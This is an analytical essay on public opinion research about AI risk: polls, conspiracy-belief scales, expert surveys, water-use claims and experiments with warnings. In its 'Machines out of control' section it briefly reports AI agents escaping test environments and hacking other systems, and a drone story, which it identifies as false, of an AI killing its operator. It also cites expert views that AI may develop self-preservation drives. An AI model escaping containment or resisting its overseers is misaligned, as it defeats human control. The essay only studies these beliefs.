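American liberals have become much more worried since 2023 that AI will end humanity, and conservatives have not, as the first two rows below show. Other surveys find gaps of very different sizes.

| Poll | Answer | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 |
| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
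| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | 9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | AI's effect on the US will be negative | 41% of Democrats | 36% of Republicans | 5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% of Democrats | 58% of Republicans | 22 |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
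| YouGov, September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |

In the Politico poll, most Harris voters and most Trump voters saw some danger in AI, and the same share of each group was "almost certain" that it could wipe out humanity. The parties differ more over how serious the risks are and what the government should do. In the same poll, 58 percent of Harris voters wanted to pause development, compared with 44 percent of Trump voters. But most Republicans and most Democrats agreed that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

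The change since 2023 is the strongest evidence that AI is becoming a party issue, because YouGov tracked the same concern over time. It is also recent, and in October 2025 Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI.

Identity-protective reasoning could explain why only liberals became more worried. Liberals and conservatives lived through the same three years of news, and Trump resisted a slowdown, partly because he feared that China would gain an advantage. That gave conservatives who admire him a reason to discount the danger and liberals who oppose him a reason to take it seriously. But liberals could also have become more worried without protecting an identity. If they trust this administration less than the last one to manage AI, it is reasonable for them to think the same technology is riskier now. Pew's finding that Democrats have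 lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fits both explanations. A survey that followed the same people through a change of president could help distinguish them.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found much less division in a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Their paper, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, examines why AI had not yet become a strongly polarised issue, although many people may lose their jobs to it. They randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and jobs by a fictitious politician, or no statement. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions.

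Among people who saw no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised the share wanting intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. None of the statements made people significantly more willing to sign, and the optimistic and balanced ones reduced the share willing to do so by 3 and 3.5 points.

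The statements also brought people's views closer together, the reverse of what Kahan and colleagues had seen. The optimistic statement reduced the demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement increased worry about job losses mostly among those who were initially optimistic. Left-wing and right-wing participants did not respond significantly differently. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties look for issues that divide voters and so have had little to gain from this one.

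The experiment and the YouGov figures can be reconciled. Although the paper appeared in March 2026, its survey ran in October and November 2024, before most of the rise in concern that Quinnipiac and Gallup recorded. The survey was about jobs, a common worry on both sides, while YouGov asked about the end of humanity. Most importantly, the politician was fictitious. Readers could not tell whether he was on their side, so political identity had little chance to affect their answers. The result might have been quite different if the same statements had been attributed to Trump and Harris.

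The effects did not last either. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, they found no remaining difference in policy preferences between the groups. But a single speech is a weak imitation of a political campaign, in which party leaders repeat their positions for months.

AI could still divide the public by how much people use it rather than by party. In the Annenberg survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month thought its effect on the United States over the next ten years would be negative, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. This 25-point gap is five times as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Whatever the reason for it, the two groups will have different experience with AI when they hear the next warning.

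## Do people tell well-founded AI worries from unfounded ones?

Trust helps explain which warnings about AI people believe, but not how well they tell sound warnings from unfounded ones. Someone who trusts scientists may be just as good or bad at spotting a false alarm as someone who trusts nobody. To measure that ability, researchers would have to show people both sound and unfounded claims about AI and count how many of each they believe.

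### The missing test

Such a test might ask the same people to judge 60 claims. Twenty would be sound, for example that criminals use AI to copy the voices of people's relatives. Twenty would be empty, for example that COVID-19 vaccines contain tiny chips for a global surveillance system. The other 20 would be unresolved, for example that AI will leave most people without paid work. Researchers would use the sound and empty claims to calculate discrimination, the signal detection measure of how well people tell the two apart. The unresolved claims couldn't count towards that score, but they would help identify overconfidence, since the evidence doesn't justify certainty either way.

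The sound and empty claims would have to be equally frightening, because if the empty ones were more dramatic, people could score well just by dismissing dramatic claims. The researchers would also have to date their answer key, because a claim that was empty in 2023 may be sound by 2026. A short list of claims would give an unreliable score for any one person. Someone who believes eight of ten sound claims and three of ten empty ones has a d′ of about 1.37, which would fall to 1.05 if they stopped believing one sound claim.

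No published study seems to have tested whether people can tell well-founded AI worries from unfounded ones, but psychologists have run similar tests with news headlines. A 2025 analysis by Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay pooled studies of nearly 200,000 people. It found that people generally rate true headlines as more accurate than false ones, and are slightly more likely to doubt a true headline than to believe a false one. That is encouraging, but headlines usually make claims about past events, while many warnings about AI are about the future.

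For Focaldata's *Misinformation in the age of AI*, pollsters asked people how true various claims seemed, from neutral facts to plain falsehoods. The claims were about charities and other sectors, not the dangers of AI. Focaldata wanted to test whether the most damaging claims are untrue or unprovable but draw on real facts. Several popular claims about AI are of this kind.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question for AI. The study used 24 short scenarios, modelled on real incidents, about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. In one, a person cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for nut-free recipes, and Waso suggests one that contains nuts. Each of 960 Americans read one scenario. Half learned how it ended and rated how likely something similar was in real life. The others read only the beginning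 and had to work out what might go wrong.

Most people knew about failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as companies collecting training data improperly. Similarly, among older dangers, people notice tornadoes more readily than diabetes. But all the scenarios described failures that really happen, so a person who expected AI to fail at everything would have looked perfectly informed. About 20 people saw each version of each scenario, too few to compare scenarios.

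Other surveys also fail to test whether people reject unfounded worries. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70 percent of 1,503 Americans said in May 2025 that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. In the University of Wisconsin's *Public Attitudes on AI*, only 25.6 percent thought that AI systems can distinguish true from false, and 22.3 percent thought that they make the right decisions without human supervision. All of these doubts are well founded, so the answers don't show whether the same people would reject an unfounded one.

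Surveys that ask how likely various dangers are give a better hint, because alarm alone wouldn't lead people to rank the dangers correctly. In the German survey of 71 statements, people thought that criminals would very probably misuse AI and that AI would probably not destroy humanity. Li and colleagues cite a study by Tolsdorf and others in which people thought most chatbot risks were unlikely, except for unhelpful answers and misinformation. People therefore seem to rank the dangers they have already met or read about as most likely. That order is sensible, but it doesn't show that they would reject a false claim about one of those dangers.

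### Who believes in AI conspiracies?

Worry about AI may simply reflect a general tendency to suspect conspiracies. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024, *Attitudes Towards AI*) surveyed 298 people about their personality and general attitude to AI, and found that those with a stronger conspiracy mentality viewed AI more negatively. Babiker, Alshakhsi and colleagues (2025, *Attitude Towards AI*) surveyed 281 people in Britain and 281 in the Arab world and found that belief in conspiracy theories was associated with more fear of AI.

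Conspiracy mentality can't be the main source of public concern, though. About 80 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI concerned them at least somewhat. Even if the most conspiracy-minded fifth of the population were all concerned, they would make up only a quarter of the concerned. A readiness to suspect powerful people also means a lower threshold for believing accusations against them, so it should lead people to accept more true accusations as well as more false ones. Neither study asked about specific claims that the researchers could score as true or false.

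Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Future*, tried to measure belief in AI conspiracies directly. They asked 788 people in Türkiye, recruited through social media and with an average age of 25, how strongly they agreed with 44 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. They kept 30 of the statements, in five groups, as the Artificial Intelligence Conspiracy Beliefs Scale.

People's scores on the scale correlated at 0.51 with their general belief in conspiracy theories, measured with statements such as that somebody is hiding evidence of contact with aliens. This suggests that the two have something in common. But the scores correlated more strongly, at 0.65, with anxiety about AI taking people's jobs, a common worry that doesn't involve a conspiracy. Some of that overlap is expected because both questionnaires were about AI, but a measure of conspiracy belief should be easier to tell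 apart from ordinary worry.

| Group of statements | Average agreement (1–5) | People with high school only | Graduates | Correlation with general conspiracy belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global control | 3.4 | 3.29 | 3.51 | 0.44 |
| Disinformation | 3.7 | 3.48 | 3.79 | 0.42 |
| Human labour and intelligence | 3.9 | 3.78 | 4.01 | 0.43 |
| Arms rivalry and world peace | 4.0 | 3.88 | 4.06 | 0.46 |
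| Relationships and social influence | 4.0 | 3.80 | 4.11 | 0.38 |

Participants agreed most with the statements about relationships and the arms race, and least with those about global control, which come closest to describing a secret plot. Nearly everyone in this young and well-educated group agreed with at least some of the statements, so agreement alone doesn't show conspiracy thinking.

Graduates scored higher than people with only a high school education, 3.75 against 3.51 on the whole scale. Researchers usually find that educated people believe fewer conspiracy theories, so this is a second sign that the scale also measures informed concern. The evidence is weak because the sample was not representative and only 92 of the 788 people had stopped at high school. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was statistically significant for disinformation and relationships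 but not for global control.

### Real worries on a list of conspiracies

The problem is with the statements. Lin and colleagues started with 49, including one that AI systems will surpass human intelligence and become capable of ruling people. This forecast may be right or wrong, but it doesn't require anyone to be plotting, and many AI experts take forecasts like it seriously.

Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, define conspiracy theories as claims that malicious groups secretly cause important events. Yet one of the ten statements in their study was that governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly, infringing their privacy. Much of this is real and publicly known. The American company Clearview AI collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool to search them. Privacy regulators in several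 European countries fined it. "Constantly" is an exaggeration for most people in most countries, but someone who agrees with the statement may have read about such cases.

A total score doesn't show whether a person can tell well-founded worries from unfounded ones. Suppose that three of ten statements are documented and three are invented. A person who believes only the documented ones can get the same score as a person who believes only the invented ones, even though the first is right about all six and the second is wrong about all six.

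Zhao and colleagues also ran experiments to find out what makes people believe such statements. In the first, 400 Americans read about an imaginary shopping app called ShopWise. The descriptions varied in whether the app needed instructions from its users and whether it served their interests or its developers'. Participants then rated statements such as that governments or corporations use ShopWise to collect personal information in order to control society. A second experiment used a bank's chatbot, and a third used the shopping app again, in the United States and China.

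| Average belief, from 1 to 7 | Less autonomous AI | More autonomous AI | AI serves users | AI serves its makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, US | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| Bank chatbot, US | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| Shopping app, US and China | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

Describing AI as more autonomous or as serving its makers raised belief every time. The averages all stayed below 4, the middle of the scale, so even the more suspicious groups leaned towards disbelief.

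The researchers treat the increases as a growth in conspiracy belief, but the text also gave readers relevant information. A bank chatbot that can give customers personal answers without asking them anything must get information about them from somewhere else. An app that puts its developers' interests first is more likely to sell users' data. People who became more suspicious after reading this were responding to evidence, as people should when judging a warning. The text gave them no reason to think that anyone wanted to control society, but the statement combined that idea with the collection of personal information, so we can't tell which part a reader accepted.

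In an earlier survey of 300 Americans, the same researchers found a correlation of 0.78 between belief in human plots involving AI and belief in plots by AI itself. This correlation doesn't show whether people separate documented claims from fantastic ones, because it would be just as strong if everyone had rated the documented claims two points higher than they did. A study of that question would compare the average ratings of the two kinds of claim.

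### Where the experts split

Experts disagree about extinction, the most frightening claim about AI, so no fair test could mark people right or wrong on it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts which of the usual arguments they accepted. Most were academics, and about ten worked on AI safety. They also rated statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

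| Statement | Experts who agreed | Safety researchers (1–5) | Academics (1–5) | Industry (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
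| Future AI will be a tool without goals of its own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The experts' answers fell into two clusters. Some see AI as a tool that people can control, and they tend to believe that they could switch it off and that the risks are overstated. Others see advanced AI as an agent that might acquire its own aims and resist being switched off. More than half of the experts expected advanced AI to have drives for self-preservation and control, an idea similar to one on the Turkish researchers' list of conspiracy beliefs.

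The two groups overlap. Since 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43 percent thought people overstate it, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. They think the risk is real but that others exaggerate it.

Field suspects that some of the scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Sixty-three percent of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Among experts who knew the research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

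But the evidence for that explanation is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the view that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that view among experts. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about a danger have more reason to read about it. Field gave the experts a short text to read, either a warning about advanced AI or an ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed. If ignorance were the main obstacle, a good explanation should have changed a few more minds, although one short passage is a weak test.

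Field emailed 1,090 people and only about 10 percent answered, so the 111 respondents may be unusually interested in the question. They also answered before the rapid progress of 2026, and fewer experts would probably now call AGI too distant to matter. But other surveys also show a wide spread of views. Field cites a survey of several thousand AI researchers in which roughly 40 percent gave catastrophic outcomes at least a one in ten chance. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, has put it near zero.

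The camps disagree about how AI systems that do not yet exist will behave, and researchers cannot test those systems in blinded trials as they did phone signals. The risk is therefore unresolved, and researchers cannot show that an ordinary person's estimate of 5 percent or 40 percent is wrong. Few experts share the view of the 17 percent of Americans who told Politico's pollsters that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Most experts also disagree with people who find the idea absurd, since 77 percent of Field's sample thought that researchers should be concerned.

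### A bottle of water for every email

Claims about AI's use of water are easier to check, because water is measurable. Since September 2024 people have often repeated that a chatbot uses a bottle of water, about 500 millilitres, to write a 100-word email. ECOticias' *A 100-word email written with ChatGPT may use about 17.6 fluid ounces* (2026) still repeated the figure that June, but noted that it had not been directly measured.

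The claim grew out of serious research. In 2023 a team including Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, estimated that an older model used a bottle of water for every 10 to 50 answers, counting the water used to cool the computers and to generate their electricity. The *Washington Post* then published the much higher figure, which it had calculated with Ren for a newer model. In *I might have found the specific way*, the blogger Andy Masley traces the jump to an assumption that each query takes 140 watt-hours of electricity.

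Companies have since published their own figures. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of energy and 0.26 millilitres of cooling water. Mistral, a French AI company, estimated that an answer of about a page uses 45 millilitres of water.

| Source | Water per query | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post*, 2024 | About 500 ml | Cooling and electricity, for a 100-word email |
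| Ren's team, 2023 | 10–50 ml | Cooling and electricity, for an older model |
| Mistral, 2025 | 45 ml | A life-cycle count, for about a page of text |
| Masley | 2.2 ml | Cooling in an average US data centre |
| Google, 2025 | 0.26 ml | Cooling, for a typical text prompt |

These figures cover different things, and Google had an interest in reporting a low one. But the bottle-of-water estimate depends on how much electricity a query is assumed to use. If a query takes 0.24 watt-hours instead of 140, and the rest of the calculation stays the same, the estimate falls to less than a millilitre. Long tasks by AI agents use far more electricity than a short question, so no single figure fits every use. For an ordinary email, though, the popular claim is too high by a factor of at least ten, and probably several hundred.

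Each AI query uses little water, but the total can still be large. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) estimates that AI will account for 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water by 2027. The Star's *How much water does AI actually use?* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast of about 1.07 billion cubic metres a year by 2028. Much of the gap arises because the higher estimate includes water that power stations draw and then return to rivers. Even that estimate is less than 0.2 percent of the roughly 4,000 billion cubic metres of fresh water the world withdraws each year.

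A data centre that is harmless beside a large river can seriously strain the water supply in a dry valley, so data centres' share of the world's water use is a poor guide to their effect on a particular town. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres were using more than a quarter of the city's water by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The city went to court to keep the figure from a newspaper but later released it. Worry about local water is therefore well founded in some places, while worry about the water used for one's own emails has almost no basis.

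Surveys rarely separate well-founded AI worries from unfounded ones, and one pollster repeated a weak claim to its respondents. Verasight's *Most Americans don't realize ChatGPT conversations use water* (2023) reports that 10 percent of 1,000 people surveyed said they were aware that an average ChatGPT conversation requires about 16 ounces of water. The question presented a rough estimate as a fact, so people who hadn't heard it may have come away believing it.

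EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, found in a 2025 poll that 72 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment (*Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*). People were more worried about AI than about other industries known for high emissions. They were probably wrong if they meant present emissions, since all data centres together used only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, but they had a better case if they meant growth. As in Türkiye, more educated people were more concerned. Forty-five percent of college graduates were very concerned, compared with 25 percent of people who had not finished high school.

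The ADM+S Centre's *Australians aware of AI's environmental costs* (2026) found that many Australians knew AI has environmental costs, but few had thought about how their own use contributes. The centre presents this as a gap in awareness, but if one person's queries matter little and where a data centre is built matters a good deal, these Australians were worrying about roughly the right thing.

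The right answer is also not always clear. *From Perception to Action* (2026) asked 77 people how many ChatGPT prompts use as much energy as one full charge of an iPhone 14. It concluded that 88 percent of them misjudged chatbots' energy use, some guessing too high and some too low, although more than half had said they were well aware of it. The phone's battery holds about 12.7 watt-hours. That is enough for about 53 prompts at Google's figure of about 0.24 watt-hours a prompt, but only about four at an older, widely quoted estimate of 3 watt-hours, so someone who had read the news carefully could have given either answer.

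### What a true but partial message does

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested how easily such beliefs change. They randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. One group read nothing, two read that AI could cut energy use and carbon emissions from buildings, and two read that AI's demand for electricity could rival that of whole countries. Within each pair, one group's text cited a scientific study as its source and the other's cited a news report. The texts did not address water.

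People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. Reading one hopeful paragraph raised the average by about 20.5 points and reading one gloomy paragraph lowered it by about 29.4, which left two similar groups about 50 points apart. Whether the paragraph cited a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

Both messages came from published work, and a reader could accept both, because AI can save electricity in one building and use it in another. The size of the shift suggests that most people had no firm opinion. They seemed to notice this, because those who had read any message rated their own knowledge about four or five points lower on a 100-point scale than those who had read none.

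The messages also changed attitudes to AI beyond their own subject. The gloomy message lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points and their intention to use chatbots by 9.3. The hopeful message, which was about heating and cooling buildings, made people without a chatbot subscription more likely to say they would buy one. People were distinguishing poorly between different claims about AI, since the electricity demand of data centres gives little reason to revise one's view of AI in medicine.

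The experiment contained no false message, so it can't show whether people would have resisted one. The gloomy text did include a dated estimate that adding AI to every Google search would use 29.2 terawatt-hours a year, as much electricity as Ireland. That implies about 9 watt-hours a search, nearly 40 times what Google later reported for a typical prompt. Readers couldn't have known this and had no reason to distrust a figure from a scientific journal. A good follow-up would add the bottle-of-water claim as a third message. If it moved people as much as the accurate claims did, that would show that they judge such messages by tone rather than truth.

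### Machines out of control

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published an experiment in which chatbots bargained with one another over books, hats and balls. The researchers had rewarded the bots for good deals but not for using English, so the bots drifted into repetitive phrases that no person would use. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the set-up to keep the language readable. By the end of July, news sites were saying that Facebook had shut down machines that had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, publicly called the coverage irresponsible.

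In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a London conference about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from attacking its targets. The story spread worldwide within days. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. He added that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

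Then, in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents of this kind, in which AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

People who believe stories about runaway machines because they resemble films would have believed all three of these reports, while people who dismiss anything that sounds like science fiction would have rejected them all. Neither approach separates true stories from false ones, although the sceptics looked wise in 2023 and the believers looked wise in 2026. Pollsters have not asked the same people about all three reports, so nobody knows how many Americans belong to either group or how many judged the reports more accurately.

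Readers could not have told the true story from the false ones just by who was speaking. A colonel describing a failure in his own service seems to be speaking against his employer's interest, yet his story was false. Readers who waited a few days would have done better, because the Air Force and Facebook's researchers soon contradicted the false stories, while the companies involved had confirmed the true one. Waiting is risky when a danger is urgent, but a reader at home seldom has to act on the day a story breaks.

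A false story can still contain a reasonable warning. The story that a drone killed its operator was false, so anyone who repeated it as news was wrong. But half of Field's experts had some sympathy with the worry behind it, that a system might treat the people supervising it as obstacles to its goal. A questionnaire that asked only whether people had believed the drone story would count that worry as a mistake.

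## What happens when the public is warned?

The false story of a drone that killed its operator could frighten a reader as much as the true reports of AI agents escaping their test environments. People who only want the public to worry about losing control of AI might be happy with both, but those who want it to judge the danger accurately would regret the false story, even if the worry behind it is reasonable.

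Research on warnings often doesn't separate moving people to act from helping them judge accurately. In a typical experiment, researchers show people a warning about AI, ask how worried they are or which policies they support, and count more worry or more support as success. But more worry may only mean that it takes less to make people cautious. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a warning about AI makes people better at telling sound claims from empty ones.

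Academics ran some of the experiments on AI warnings, and groups that want the public to demand stricter rules ran others. A campaign group looks for the message that moves people most, so it has little reason to check whether that message leaves people more alarmed than the evidence justifies.

### How far does one warning move people?

Before and after a warning, three studies measured how likely people thought it was that AI would destroy humanity or take away its power.

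*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis, 2023) reports a study of 500 people who each watched a video or read an article about the danger of AI causing human extinction. Their average estimate of the chance of this happening within a century rose by half. The study was done for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, and had no comparison group that watched an unrelated video. Some of the rise may therefore have come from people answering the same question twice and guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

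The research group AI Impacts did include a comparison in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each participant in its main poll read one of eleven texts. Ten argued that AI might threaten humanity, and the eleventh had the same introduction but said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. After reading, 20 percent of people raised their estimate of the danger, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged. People rated the music text the third most compelling of the eleven, although it did little to raise their estimates. This suggests that people who call an argument compelling may not mean that it supports its conclusion.

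The third study took place at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book's argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes, and the audience also asked questions. Kestin and Soares themselves wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which analyses the answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who came.

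| Study | Who took part | The warning | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgiadis | 500 Americans and Dutch people | One video or article | 13.5% | 20.3% |
| AI Impacts | 500 Americans | One short argument | 24% | About 1.3 points higher |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk | About an hour of talk and discussion | 50.5% | 56.9% |

The three groups answered differently worded questions, so their starting points are not comparable. The changes are all modest. The Harvard result is usually reported as a rise in the median estimate from 50 to 70 percent, which makes it sound larger. But attendees chose from seven bands, and the median moved up one band, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. A median can move that far when only a few people near the middle change their answers, and 54 of the 89 attendees chose the same band both times.

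Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Before the event, the newcomers' estimates were similar to those of people who knew the subject well, and afterwards they were higher. The newcomers may have learned arguments that the others had already considered, or one skilled speaker may have persuaded them to raise their estimates too much.

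Confidence rose along with the estimates, which Kestin and Soares took as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They are probably right, but people convinced by a bad argument would also feel surer. No one can say whether the audience's estimates became more accurate. AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent in 2023, but they answered before much of AI's recent progress, and the Harvard question told people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

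When AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument in an early round of its study, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. Estimates mostly rose in later rounds without the counterarguments. A campaigner trying to persuade people would therefore leave the counterarguments out, although readers need them to judge the case accurately.

The argument that did worst at raising estimates was an appeal to expert opinion, in which participants read that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". The average participant had started at 24 percent, and one commenter suggested that people may have moved towards the experts' lower figure. That would be a sensible response to the evidence, even though it would count as a failure to persuade.

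*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more selective change. In the study, 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic AI risks. Readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe, but their views on AI replacing human workers hardly changed. The result on loss of control was inconclusive. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, some of which said that the software "thinks" or "makes decisions". This human-like wording made little or no difference to their opinions, at least after one reading.

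### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers measured what people thought of the risks and did not try to get them to act.

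Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about catastrophe, present harms or benefits, or read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely the outcomes were and how serious they would be.

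In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Their rating for present harms also rose, by 0.18. In the third experiment, the increases were 0.25 and 0.12, but the increase for present harms was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The main sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of significance after correction. The third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, found a rise too small to distinguish from zero. Across all groups in that experiment, people thought present harms were much likelier than catastrophes but expected both to have about the same impact if they happened. The title of the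 University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, blurs the difference between likelihood and impact.

So warnings about extinction probably do not make readers care less about present harms such as biased software. But in the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised concern about present harms nearly two thirds as much as they raised concern about catastrophe, although they were not about present harms. That looks partly like a general increase in alarm about AI, since reading about one risk should not make people more worried about a different one.

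The experiments also cannot settle the wider dispute. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, while the critics worry about what newspapers cover, what governments fund and which experts ministers consult. Ministers have limited time, so one risk could take their attention from another even if readers can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same distinction between readers and institutions and leaves the question about institutions open.

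### What moves people to act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say openly in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that they want to mobilise the public. They work for the agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each. Everyone therefore saw each message about three times, alongside different messages each time.

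Jobs ranked first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality, mental health and extinction lost more comparisons than they won. Extinction ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The method only ranks the messages against each other. A trial that compared six headache pills with one another but not with a placebo would have the same weakness, because it couldn't show which pills worked, if any. Participants also only chose among messages, and nobody checked whether they later signed a petition or wrote to a politician, so even the top-ranked message might produce little action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw the threat to jobs as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

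Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weak result for extinction partly by terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death. They say they have not tested this on AI, and research on other warnings gives it little support. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled studies of fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger to get people to act on it. Of the 248 samples, 89 saw a message that mentioned death, and none of the theory's three predictions about such messages held up. However, most people in those studies read about a danger to themselves, not about everyone dying.

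Fear appeals work on average, though modestly. People who saw one ended up 0.29 standard deviations closer to what the message recommended than people who saw a milder message or none. This means the average person who saw one was closer to the recommendation than about 61 percent of the others. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which contradicts the common belief that frightened people stop paying attention.

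Warnings have a larger effect when they say that the recommended action works. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Warnings had an effect of 0.35 standard deviations when they said that the action would prevent the harm, and 0.18 when they did not. Telling people that they were able to take the action did not increase the effect, although according to leading theories a message needs both kinds of information.

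About 80 percent of these comparisons were on health, where a person can act alone, for example by getting a vaccine or stopping smoking. For the environment and social issues, which are closer to AI, the average effect was only 0.06. Even for health, most researchers measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found only one that measured behaviour, and there the fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

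This suggests a simpler reason why extinction does badly as a theme. Someone afraid of lung cancer can stop smoking, but the most a reader can do about extinction is press others to act, and nobody can honestly promise that this will work.

An Oxford master's student tested how the tone of articles about AI affects readers in an experiment with 1,200 Americans, summarised in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* One group read a frightening article about catastrophic AI risk, one read a hopeful article about efforts to prevent it, one read a mixture of the two, and one read nothing. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, with 9 percent of its readers giving the highest possible rating, compared with 2 percent of those who read nothing. It also raised support for a six-month pause in development the most.

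All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator by similar amounts. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences were not significant. It seems to have worked partly by making regulation look more effective, which fits research on health messages. But the study used only one article for each tone, so something else in the text may explain the result. Johanna, the student, also says the study tested too many things at once.

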